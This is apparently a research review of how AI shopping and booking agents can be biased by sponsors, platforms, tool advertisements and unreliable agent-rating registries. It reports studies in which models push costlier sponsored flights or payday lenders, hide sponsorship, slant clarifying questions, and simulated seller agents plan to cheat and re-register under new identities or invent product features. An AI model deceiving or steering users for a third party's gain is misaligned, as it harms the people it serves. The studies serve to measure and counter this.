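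The artificial shop is the weaker part. In *ShopGym*, Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built copies of live online shops with invented brands and products, and gave agents corresponding tasks in both. The agents' success rates in the copies closely followed those in the real shops, and they failed in similar ways. This is good evidence that a simulation can measure whether an agent finds a product or uses a filter correctly, but it does not establish that an agent choosing among several acceptable products would make the same choice in both places.

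Real sites also create obstacles that a simplified shop leaves out. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that agents complete far fewer tasks on live sites than earlier results suggested, and that it is often unclear whether the agent or the site is at fault. If an agent prefers one kettle but cannot open the delivery page, it may buy another kettle elsewhere, which would look like a preference for the second kettle in the sales figures. The test shop that Allouah and colleagues used had no separate product pages, so it could not capture this kind of failure.

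Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closer to real trade. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who could not intervene once bargaining began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One employee received a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

The company also ran three parallel markets whose deals nobody carried out. In two of these, it randomly gave some people the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5. Across all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, at a median price of $12. People with Haiku did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for people with Opus. The price gaps reflect bargaining skill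 rather than which suppliers an agent favours, and the participants were volunteers from one company. Still, users who cannot tell that their agent has paid too much are unlikely to notice that it always picks the seller who answers first.

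## AI buyer agents and tools that earn commissions

An agent that always takes the first offer can harm its user even if nobody pays it to. Payments add a bias that someone profits from and so has a reason to keep. Suppose a traveller asks a booking site's assistant to find her a flight. The site's owner can instruct the assistant to favour airlines that pay, or to ask her only about what those airlines do well. The owner of the fare-search tool can add links that earn a commission. The marketplace can also sell the top places on its list, so the assistant may book a worse flight for her even while trying to serve her faithfully.

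### Instructions to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, suggested giving priority to a few sponsoring airlines but did not require it, so a model could put the customer first without disobeying. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had two flights to choose from, and the sponsor's flight cost about twice as much as the other. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline could not explain the results.

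Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsor's more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, Qwen3 Next 70%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. A booking site that switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to Grok 4.1 Fast could sell that flight about three times as often with the same instructions. Larger models treated customers better in the Claude and Gemini families, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

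The customers' messages also contained hints about their jobs and circumstances. On average, the models recommended the sponsor's flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude Opus 4.5. Letting the models reason before answering raised the rate for well-off customers by 17.5 points. Well-off customers can more easily afford the extra $700, but no customer benefits from paying it.

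*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two of the original 23, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. It also varied the site's commission and the customer's wealth. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsor's flight.

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
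| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

The size of the commission had almost no effect, while the customer's wealth had a very large one. Wu and colleagues likewise found that models responded more consistently to the customer's interests than to the size of the commission. An adviser in Inderst and Ottaviani's model would favour the sponsor less if it paid less, but GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have favoured sponsors because it was asked to, regardless of how much they paid. If newer models behave the same way, capping commissions would not improve their advice unless operators also changed the instructions.

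Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest does not reliably help either. When Wu and colleagues tried this, many models recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90% of the time.

In another test, the customer asked to book a flight they had already chosen, on an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsor's flight, and GPT-5.1 did so more than 90% of the time when it reasoned first. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight, but on average, 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsor's flight did not disclose the sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never disclosed it, although it was among the models least likely to recommend a sponsor. The disclosure figures are less reliable than the others because a language model graded the replies. When Maier and colleagues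 had three models grade the same 1,000 replies, one found hidden sponsorship in 5% of them and the other two in about a third.

Wu and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, so their results show what would happen if an operator used such instructions, not whether any operator does. The companies have since released newer models.

### What the user can do about it

Maier and colleagues tried adding a short request to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsor's flight.

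| Request | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The request for a table worked better than any change the researchers tried on the operator's side. A system prompt instruction to serve only the customer cut GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request for a table cut it to zero. The starting rate of 46.9% depends on which model grades the replies (it was 65% and 71% with the other two graders), but the table request reduced it to below 2% with all three.

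This request also includes an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, which leaves little room for favouritism. That rule suits two flights that differ mainly in price, but a tenant who wants a lasting boiler repair has no rule that simple to give. She might more naturally ask the model to act as an independent adviser, which was the least effective of the four requests.

The researchers did not try these requests in their most worrying test, in which a user in financial trouble asked for advice and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans. The open-weight models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Of the ten models that Wu and colleagues tested in this way, nine recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, while the tenth, Claude Opus 4.5, did so in at most 1% of replies.

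Maier and colleagues counted promotions by searching for keywords, so a reply that warned against payday loans could count as promoting them. They read 30 replies by hand and estimated that this error rate was below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to support such a precise estimate, but an error large enough to overturn the result would probably have shown up. They argue that people in financial trouble are in no position to compare offers, which leaves the model's training as the main protection. Claude Opus 4.5's result suggests that a model can follow a sponsor's instructions in some cases and still refuse to promote something harmful.

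### Questions that favour one product

An assistant can also favour a sponsor before it recommends anything, by choosing what to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) used two copies of the same model. The first asked a simulated shopper a single question, and the second used the answer to recommend a product. Only the first was given information about which product had a sponsor.

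In one example, a shopper chooses between two similarly priced pairs of headphones with three features, labelled here as sound, comfort and battery life. Pair A scores 9, 4 and 6 out of ten on these features, and pair B scores 4, 10 and 6. The shopper gives sound 68% of the weight, comfort 22% and battery life 10%. After a small adjustment for price, A is worth 0.760 to her and B is worth 0.525.

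If B has a sponsor, the questioner can ask the shopper whether she cares more about comfort or battery life. She truthfully answers comfort, so the recommender picks B without learning that she cares most about sound. A shopper who cared most about comfort would have given the same answer, and B would have been right for her, so nobody could tell from the conversation which of the two had received good advice.

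Li ran 40 such cases. When the questioner's instructions were neutral, the recommender picked the sponsored product 40% of the time. When Li told the questioner to ask about the sponsor's strongest feature and leave out the rival's, the share rose to 70%. Twelve shoppers ended up with a worse product and none with a better one. Replacing the recommending model with a simple statistical rule gave nearly the same result, so the problem was the missing information, not the model's reasoning.

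A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product but asked the questioner to stay helpful, changed no choices. In the flight tests, a mild suggestion swayed most models. Li's questioner was a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, and had a different task, so the results may differ because newer models resist mild pressure better or because questions are harder to slant than recommendations.

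Checking only the final recommendation would miss this kind of influence. Li had another model judge 20 of the conversations with slanted questions. It found all 20 recommendations consistent with what the shopper had said, even though five left her noticeably worse off. When the same model assessed whether the question had covered the real trade-off between the products, it gave all 20 a failing grade.

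The shoppers and their preferences were invented, and all the cases followed one template. Li does not suggest that any platform asks slanted questions today, but platforms would have many opportunities to do so. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT asked a clarifying question in 82% of answers that recommended products, and Gemini in 94%. Li also cites research on how to auction sponsored questions to advertisers.

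### Advertisements in an agent's tools

Agents often get their information from tools that other people run. Many connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server offers tools, such as a hotel search, and describes what each one does. The agent's model picks a tool and fills in the request, and the server's reply goes into the text the model reads before it answers. If the reply contains an advertisement, the user will know only if the model mentions it.

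In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched for such advertisements in November 2026. They contacted 332,130 server addresses, of which 101,363 were open and listed what they offered. They found evidence of advertising on 579 of these open servers (0.57%). Of the 579, 226 returned advertisements in reply to test queries, and the rest only mentioned paid content in their descriptions.

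Advertising is therefore rare among servers, but the census does not show how many people use each one. One popular shopping tool could reach more people than hundreds of rarely used tools. The researchers also could not examine nearly 160,000 addresses that required a login, and commercial services may be more common among those.

Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements that Pouryousef and colleagues found carried an explicit sponsored label, and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination. Many were affiliate links, which pay a commission to whoever supplied the link if the user buys something. On about half of the 226 servers, the tool's own operator had added the advertisements. The researchers could not tell who had added about 42% of the advertisements. They identified 173 advertising networks that serve AI agents, but only ten servers mentioned one in their descriptions.

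Commissions can give a tool's operator a reason to favour a more expensive offer. Suppose the tool finds the same kettle for $47 at a shop that pays no commission and for $50 at one that pays 8%. The operator earns $4 only if the user buys the $50 kettle, so it has a reason to list that one first or leave the other out. Agents often favour whatever comes first in a list, so the order alone could decide the sale. Affiliate links don't always distort results, since a tool might choose the best kettle before adding its operator's code to the link. The census did not compare the tools' results with an unpaid ranking, so it did not measure how often commissions distort them.

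The servers adapted their advertisements to the user. Most tools returned almost the same advertisements when the researchers repeated a query, but many returned quite different ones when the researchers changed the topic or asked about the same topic with an intention to buy. The labelling stayed the same, so users who intended to buy were no better informed than those who were only curious.

Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a standard label to MCP for every paid item. The label would identify the item as sponsored, name the advertiser, explain why the tool selected the item, describe the commercial relationship and show where the link leads. The user's app could then display the label next to the item, regardless of what the model wrote. A standard that covered only advertising networks would miss most of these advertisements, because so many operators add their own.

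But operators have a reason not to use the label. Shopping agents tend to avoid products tagged "Sponsored", so an operator that used the label would lose sales to one that didn't. Apps and tool directories could detect missing labels by checking links for affiliate codes and redirects. Pouryousef and colleagues also cite a study in which the tag reduced agents' selection of a product less when they were told they worked for a booking platform. A label that only the agent reads may therefore do little good if the agent's operator also takes a commission.

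### A loyal agent in a slanted shop

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had no sponsor and no instructions to favour anyone. The agents shopped in nine simulated online marketplaces for products such as a laptop that met certain requirements and was best on certain features. Each of the 52 tasks had exactly one right answer among about 70 products.

Each marketplace had a neutral version and a slanted version, which used eight common ways of steering customers towards products the platform preferred. Both versions had the same products, prices and facts. Across five families of models, agents bought the right product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the slanted one. Even the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

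Li and colleagues also turned on the methods one at a time in a general store, again with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Steering method | Right product bought |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Sponsored products in prominent places | 63.3% |
| Search ranking that favours the platform's preferred products | 75.0% |
| Drip pricing (part of the price appears only later) | 83.3% |
| Any one of the other five, such as scarcity warnings or badges | 90.0–98.3% |
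| All eight together | 51.7% |

Prominent placement alone did nearly as much damage as all eight methods combined. In a further test, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it every time and bought it 48 times. The new position therefore changed how agents judged the product, as well as whether they noticed it.

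The agents often stopped searching too soon. In a store with 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right one in 90% of attempts when the store was neutral. In the slanted version it failed all 50 times, each time after stopping at the first page. When the user asked for two features without ranking them, it usually treated the first one mentioned as more important and bought whichever product it had inspected was best on that feature. Other failures came from choosing a product before seeing the full price.

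More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the general store from 51.7% to 90.0%. For the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra, Li and colleagues wrote software that made the agent record the user's request before browsing and gave it a tool for checking whether it had searched enough. The software raised Terra's success rate from 11.7% to 66.7% but made shopping take about 2.6 times as long. Similar advice in the agent's instructions raised the rate only to 30.0%.

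The drop to 17.3% comes from a deliberately hard test. The platform's preferred products never included the right one, whereas a real shop sometimes promotes a product that suits the user. Real shops also rarely use all eight methods at once, and most real purchases have no single right answer. The comparison still isolates the effect of the shop, because nothing else differed between the two versions. The agent earned no commissions, so disclosing commissions would not have helped these users.

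### When platforms and sellers both learn to exploit agents

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a marketplace that changes in response to AI buyer agents, unlike the marketplaces in *CAVEAT*. Six sellers offer products of different quality, and a platform ranks them. Over 20,000 rounds, the platform learns how much weight to give sellers' payments, while the sellers learn how much to pay and how much to embellish their descriptions.

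The AI shopper follows a fixed formula. It gives each product *i* a perceived value of

*U*ᵢ = *αq*ᵢ − *βp*ᵢ + *B*ᵢ,

where *q*ᵢ is the product's quality, *p*ᵢ its price and *B*ᵢ the shopper's bias towards products with a high place, a badge or a persuasive description. The shopper is more likely to pick a product with a higher *U*. What the customer really gains is the quality minus the price.

| Who learns | Customer's average gain | Change |
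|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ranking by quality) | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The separate effects of the sellers and the platform add up to a loss of 17.4%, less than half the loss when both learn together. The sellers and the platform never communicate or agree on anything. The platform learns that selling the top places is profitable, and sellers learn that persuasive descriptions work best there. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because the two sides operate at different levels of the market, unlike competitors who learn to keep prices high. Competition law usually looks for some form of coordination, so it may not apply.

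In the model, persuasive descriptions help shoppers as long as quality still affects the ranking. Better sellers earn more per sale, so they can spend more on persuasion, which draws shoppers towards good products. Persuasion becomes harmful only when the platform ranks by payment alone. Affonso concludes that regulators should focus on how the platform ranks products.

The shopper in this model is not a language model. Affonso based the shopper's biases partly on Allouah and colleagues' measurements. The shopper cannot learn to search more carefully, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so when it reasoned for longer. The 37.1% loss is relative to an ideal market that ranks only by quality, so it does not measure the harm from replacing human shoppers with AI agents, since people also respond to position and advertising.

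### How today's chatbots advertise and advise

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest plans, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. Other companies had started earlier. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) mentions advertisements in Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus.

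ChatGPT keeps advertisements separate from its answers, unlike the assistant in the flight tests. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a language model works out what the user wants over several messages, and the system holds an auction to choose an advertisement. The advertisement then appears in a "sponsored" box below the answer. As long as this separation holds, an advertiser can't pay to change what the model recommends.

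An audit cited by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that these advertisements were most common when users asked for product recommendations, appearing in 10–14% of sessions. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the audit used 91 simulated accounts and that lower-income users were more likely to see advertisements. In the flight tests, however, most models sent wealthier customers to the sponsor more often, so neither pattern necessarily holds for AI advertising in general.

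CIPPIC argues that advertisers become a second customer whose money will gradually shape the product. ChatGPT's advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company therefore has a lot to gain from making the ads more effective, but users may leave if they stop trusting the answers.

Some evidence suggests that general assistants still behave more like advisers than salespeople. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) searched 279 older conversations in which users seemed to be asking what to buy, and found no phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo" in the first replies. In 2026 tests of GPT-5.4, such phrases appeared in none of the answers to requests for a recommendation, but in about 10% of answers when the user had already mentioned buying or booking.

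Tannenbaum also gave GPT-5 Nano five invented sales situations. When told to act as a sales representative, the model proposed a next step in all five, compared with two without that instruction, but it chose the right product in only three either way. In one case it recommended a 24-month office contract to a customer who might outgrow the space in six months. Five cases prove little, but they illustrate how easily an instruction can make a model act more like a salesperson without improving its advice.

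Word counts like these cannot rule out bias, because an assistant could recommend a sponsor's flight every time without ever saying "add to cart". Tannenbaum's company is also connected with Javo, an AI sales agent, and benefits if merchants believe ordinary chatbots sell poorly.

Persuasion need not leave buyers worse off. Li describes two experiments with 2,012 people in which a persuasive chatbot led participants to choose sponsored e-books much more often than a traditional search page did. The researchers compared how participants valued the book against a dollar and found no significant difference between the groups. This comparison is a rough test of satisfaction, but few other studies have examined both real people's choices and what they thought of the result.

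Independent checks of ChatGPT's advice should become easier in Europe. In August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, which requires independent audits and data access for researchers. Auditors will need to test the version consumers use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same shopping questions to ChatGPT's website and to its programming interface moments apart, and on average only 12% of the websites shown as sources appeared in both. The recommended products also often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so a single answer favouring an advertiser's product would not show that the advertiser's money had influenced it.

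## Ratings that AI agents give one another

An AI agent that pays another to translate a document can leave a rating for the next buyer. ERC-8004 is a public standard for recording such ratings on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share and nobody can delete entries from. It has been live on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, since January 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October.

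### What a rating contains

Each registered agent has a number, and clients rate it from a wallet, an account with a public address. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) lists the main contents of a rating record: the agent's number, the client's wallet address, a numerical value, two tags for what the value measures, and a link to an optional evidence file. Clients can choose any tags. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives examples such as a quality rating of 87 out of 100, an uptime of 99.77% and a response time of 560 milliseconds.

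*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) has loosened its rules on who may leave a rating. The first draft required raters to be registered agents, and the rated agent had to authorise each client when it accepted a task. In the version now in use, any wallet can rate any agent it doesn't own or manage, without having to show that a task took place. The rating can be a number with no explanation, whereas American officials must justify a contractor's grade in writing.

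Suppose a patient who is moving abroad asks her AI assistant to have her medical records translated. The assistant hires a translation agent for $2, gets back a neatly formatted document in four seconds and rates it 95 for quality. Two weeks later, her new doctor notices that the translation lists the wrong dose for a drug. The registry has the assistant's wallet address and its score of 95, but nothing about the patient or the error.

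The standard's record has no field for the person the client acted for, or for that person's result. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, the documentation for one version of the software, lists the contents of the optional file as the agent, client, date, value and some technical categories. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an earlier draft of the specification, describes the client as a "human or agent" and allows extra fields, so an assistant could add the patient's result if it had that information. There are good reasons not to name a patient on a permanent public ledger, but the result could be recorded without her name. An assistant that serves a thousand people from one wallet counts as a single client.

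A client can revoke a rating and post another, so the assistant could correct its rating of 95 if the patient told it about the dose. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports no revocations among 980 ratings of the first 10,000 agents. One wallet submitted 645 of those ratings. The clients may have been right the first time, or they may never have heard how things turned out.

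### What the first 155,000 ratings measure

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every rating on three blockchains from the registry's launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
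| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The ratings do not share a scale. Common tags on Ethereum include trust, liveness (whether the agent is running) and response time. On Base, 732 ratings tagged "revenues" averaged about 1,640, while all 2,946 tagged "trade" were zero. The registry's summary function takes a plain average of whatever ratings the caller selects. An agent with a quality rating of 87 and a response time of 560 milliseconds would average 323.5. An agent with the same quality rating and a response time of 2,000 milliseconds would average 1,043.5, so the slower agent would look better.

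Selecting a single tag does not always help. Of 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review", half were 4 or lower and a quarter were 86 or higher, probably because some clients used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. Quicknode's site partly avoids this problem by counting only values from 0 to 100 with approved tags.

Ratings that lack this evidence may still be real, since a client might have used a free service or paid without attaching the receipt. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly use, and only 6.2% had. Some of the others may have paid from a different wallet, but most of these ratings probably didn't follow a purchase.

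Faking a rating costs almost nothing. To raise the average of *n* ratings from *m* to a target *t*, a cheat needs about *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*) extra ratings of 100. An agent with ten ratings that average 85 needs five extra ratings to reach 90, which would cost about 1.4 cents in total on Base. If nobody caps the values, a single rating of 140 would also raise the average to 90. Xiong and colleagues found that the typical agent needed only one extra rating of 100 to pass 90.

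They flagged reviewers as coordinated when the same account had supplied the first money in their wallets, either directly or through other wallets. A company that sets up wallets for many separate customers could look the same, so the flag is only a reason for suspicion. But the largest groups also rated long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and tags, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

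Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. This looks more like automated scoring than a campaign to promote particular agents.

Few of the ratings on Ethereum seem to come from registered agents. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David examined the records up to 9 June 2026 and found that ordinary accounts gave most of the feedback and agents rarely rated one another. About 95% of registered agents had no client feedback. But software can control an ordinary account, so the data can't show how many ratings AI systems wrote.

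### Honest reviewers who measure the wrong thing

Removing every fake reviewer would not make the translation agent's rating of 95 more useful to the patient. Her assistant was a real client that paid for the task and reported what it saw, but it judged speed and formatting because it could not check the dose.

Two records show how this can happen. In Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), an agent on Base has a score of 97 for "accuracy". The attached file describes a review of the agent's stated role, registration and metadata, and a check that it was present and responsive, but no test of whether its answers were correct. A second Quicknode record, also titled *Feedback #1* (2026), shows a different agent with a score of 89 for "tradingYield" and describes the same checks. SATI's guide uses that tag for an investment return, so a buyer could read the score as an 89% profit. The reviewer may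 have carried out every check honestly, and two records can't show how common this is.

Fake ratings and a poor proxy also affect the correlation between scores and user outcomes (ρ) differently. Suppose honest reviewers' scores have a ρ of 0.2, and fake ratings add random variation as large as the variation in those scores. The correlation falls to 0.14, and removing the fakes only restores it to 0.2. If the honest reviewers instead judged what users need, with a ρ of 0.9, the same fakes would reduce it to 0.64, and removing them would be far more valuable.

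Xiong and colleagues mainly measured the first problem. Their findings on tags and scales show that the numbers are hard to combine, but they did not test whether what reviewers measured matters to users.

A defence against fake identities can also leave the proxy in place. In Zhang and colleagues' proposed system, agents set limits on how much they trust one another, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these links has enough unused capacity. If honest agents have extended two links worth $10 each to a group of cheats, they can have at most $20 at risk at any one time, however many identities the cheats create. But the paying agent still decides whether the service was satisfactory. The patient's assistant would have approved the translation, which would have freed the capacity for the next customer.

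### A score built from uptime and response time

Uptime and response time are attractive to rate because software can measure them without understanding the work. SATI's guide suggests that infrastructure companies test agents regularly and publish the results, and that buyers choose whose tests to trust.

The weights model shows how far such a score can help the patient. Suppose it gives equal weight to uptime and speed (the reverse of response time). The patient cares about both, but gives accuracy four times as much weight as either. Each attribute is measured in standard deviations from the average translation agent, and uptime is unrelated to the other two. If speed and accuracy have a correlation of *c*, then

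ρ = (2 + 4*c*) / √(36 + 16*c*).

| Correlation between speed and accuracy | ρ | Patient's gain from the top scorer of 20, in standard deviations of her value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| −0.25 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.75 | −0.20 | −0.38 |

The score is quite a good guide to accuracy if better-built agents are both faster and more accurate. But if accuracy takes time, perhaps because careful agents check their translations twice, the score can be useless or misleading. It's impossible to tell from the ratings which case applies, because nobody has recorded the agents' accuracy.

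The same score could suit someone else perfectly. Suppose a shop needs the official exchange rate every minute, and every agent returns the same figure. Accuracy then drops out of the formula, and ρ is 1 if the shop weights uptime and speed equally.

The model probably understates how useful an uptime score is for rejecting agents that don't work. It treats uptime as something a buyer can trade for accuracy, but an agent that never answers is worthless however accurate it would be. Such agents may be very common. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that named at least one service. If ten out of 100 translation agents work, a patient who picks at random has a 10% chance of getting any translation. A simple test can find those ten, but it can't identify which of them translate the doses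 correctly.

### Reputation in simulated markets

In a simulation, researchers know the true quality of every product, so they can see whether ratings help buyers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which GPT-4o agents buy from one another. Sellers choose a product's real quality and the quality they advertise. Buyers see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's past ratings. They learn the real quality only after paying, then give a thumbs-up if the product was at least as good as advertised and a thumbs-down if it wasn't.

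This is a favourable test of reputation because the buyer who writes the rating also bears the result and sees it clearly. Even so, the rating measures honesty more than value, so a seller who describes poor products truthfully can have a perfect record.

Sellers in this market earn $4 on a good product sold honestly and $6 on a poor one sold as good, which costs the buyer $4. In a second version of the market, sellers can back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, or warrant. A cheated buyer can pay $1 to challenge the claim and receive the deposit. The seller then loses $2 on the sale and the buyer ends up $3 ahead. If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims, cheating earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, so honesty pays better when *p* is above a quarter.

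| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 357 | 462 |
| Purchases of misdescribed products | 46 | 14 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |

Buyers still gained overall when they had only ratings to rely on, but about 13% of their purchases were not what the seller had advertised. With warrants, the share fell to 3%. The researchers did not run a market without ratings, so they could not measure how much the ratings themselves helped. Warrants did less to prevent cheating when the researchers sent sellers messages about a price war.

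Lei and colleagues asked the sellers about their plans before the sellers acted. In the market with only ratings, all of them planned to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them, and 63% planned to return under a new identity. Returning under a new identity would work well in an open registry, where new identities are easy to create.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, study a harder version of the problem, in which the platform that keeps the scores can't tell whether product listings are true and sees only how often customers complain. AI merchants write the listings, and those told to be honest still invented features at rates of 63–80% when they had to compete. Some misled customers stay silent, and some satisfied ones complain by mistake. The simulation generates complaints with a formula instead of having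 AI agents write reviews, and the platform turns those complaints into a reputation.

Yang and colleagues ignore complaints below the rate that an honest merchant would receive by mistake, and lower a merchant's reputation for any above it:

penalty = *c*(1 + *λr*) · max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the complaint rate, *τ* the rate the platform ignores, *r* the merchant's current reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* and *λ* set the severity. With their values of 0.075 for *τ* and 3.6 for *λ*, a merchant with a complaint rate of 7% loses nothing. At 17.5%, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses about 2.7 times as much as one with a reputation of 0.2. The rule is harsher on trusted merchants because customers scrutinise them less. In the model, a misled customer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a merchant with no reputation as about one with a perfect one. Yang and colleagues assumed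 this difference and did not estimate it from real complaints.

The researchers measured harm to buyers as the share of buyers who chose a listing they would have rejected had they known the truth. For all four models, their rule gave the best combination of low harm to buyers and few lost sales for honest merchants among the policies they compared. It protected buyers partly by sending fewer of them to merchants with poor reputations. To make merchants more honest, the researchers also added a note to a merchant's instructions whenever its score fell, prompting it to reconsider its actions. A real platform could impose the penalty, but it might need the merchants' cooperation to add the note.

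Expert services are harder to rate because a customer may not know, even afterwards, whether a repair or treatment was necessary. Lei and colleagues cite a simulation of such a market that includes reputation, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026). An AI agent that buys for someone else can face the same difficulty with ordinary purchases, because its task may end before the result appears.

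None of these studies compares agents' ratings with outcomes for the people the agents act for. In Lei and colleagues' market, the buyer agent keeps what it buys and acts for no one else. Yang and colleagues check buyers' choices against the truth, but the buyers are simulated. Xiong and colleagues studied real records but left to future work the question of whether manipulated scores cause losses. Answering it would require data from outside the registry, because a rating can be traced to a wallet but not to the person who relied on the service.

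## Ways to make ratings follow the end user's outcome

A registry can't show whether its ratings are right because it has no outcome data to compare them with. Environmental regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same problem with pollution audits. In an experiment there, researchers changed the auditors' pay and sent a second team to repeat some of their measurements, and the audit reports became far more accurate.

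### Paying and checking the rater

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, with readings of the pollutants in their waste water and chimney gases. The factory hires and pays the auditor. A clean report keeps the factory out of trouble and helps the auditor get more work, while the people who live nearby bear the pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors probably skipped some of the readings.

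Researchers and the state regulator ran a two-year experiment at 473 factories. About half kept the old system. The researchers assigned each of the others an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

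The airborne dust readings show the effect clearly. An auditor who wants to pass a factory without attracting attention will report a figure just below the legal limit. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

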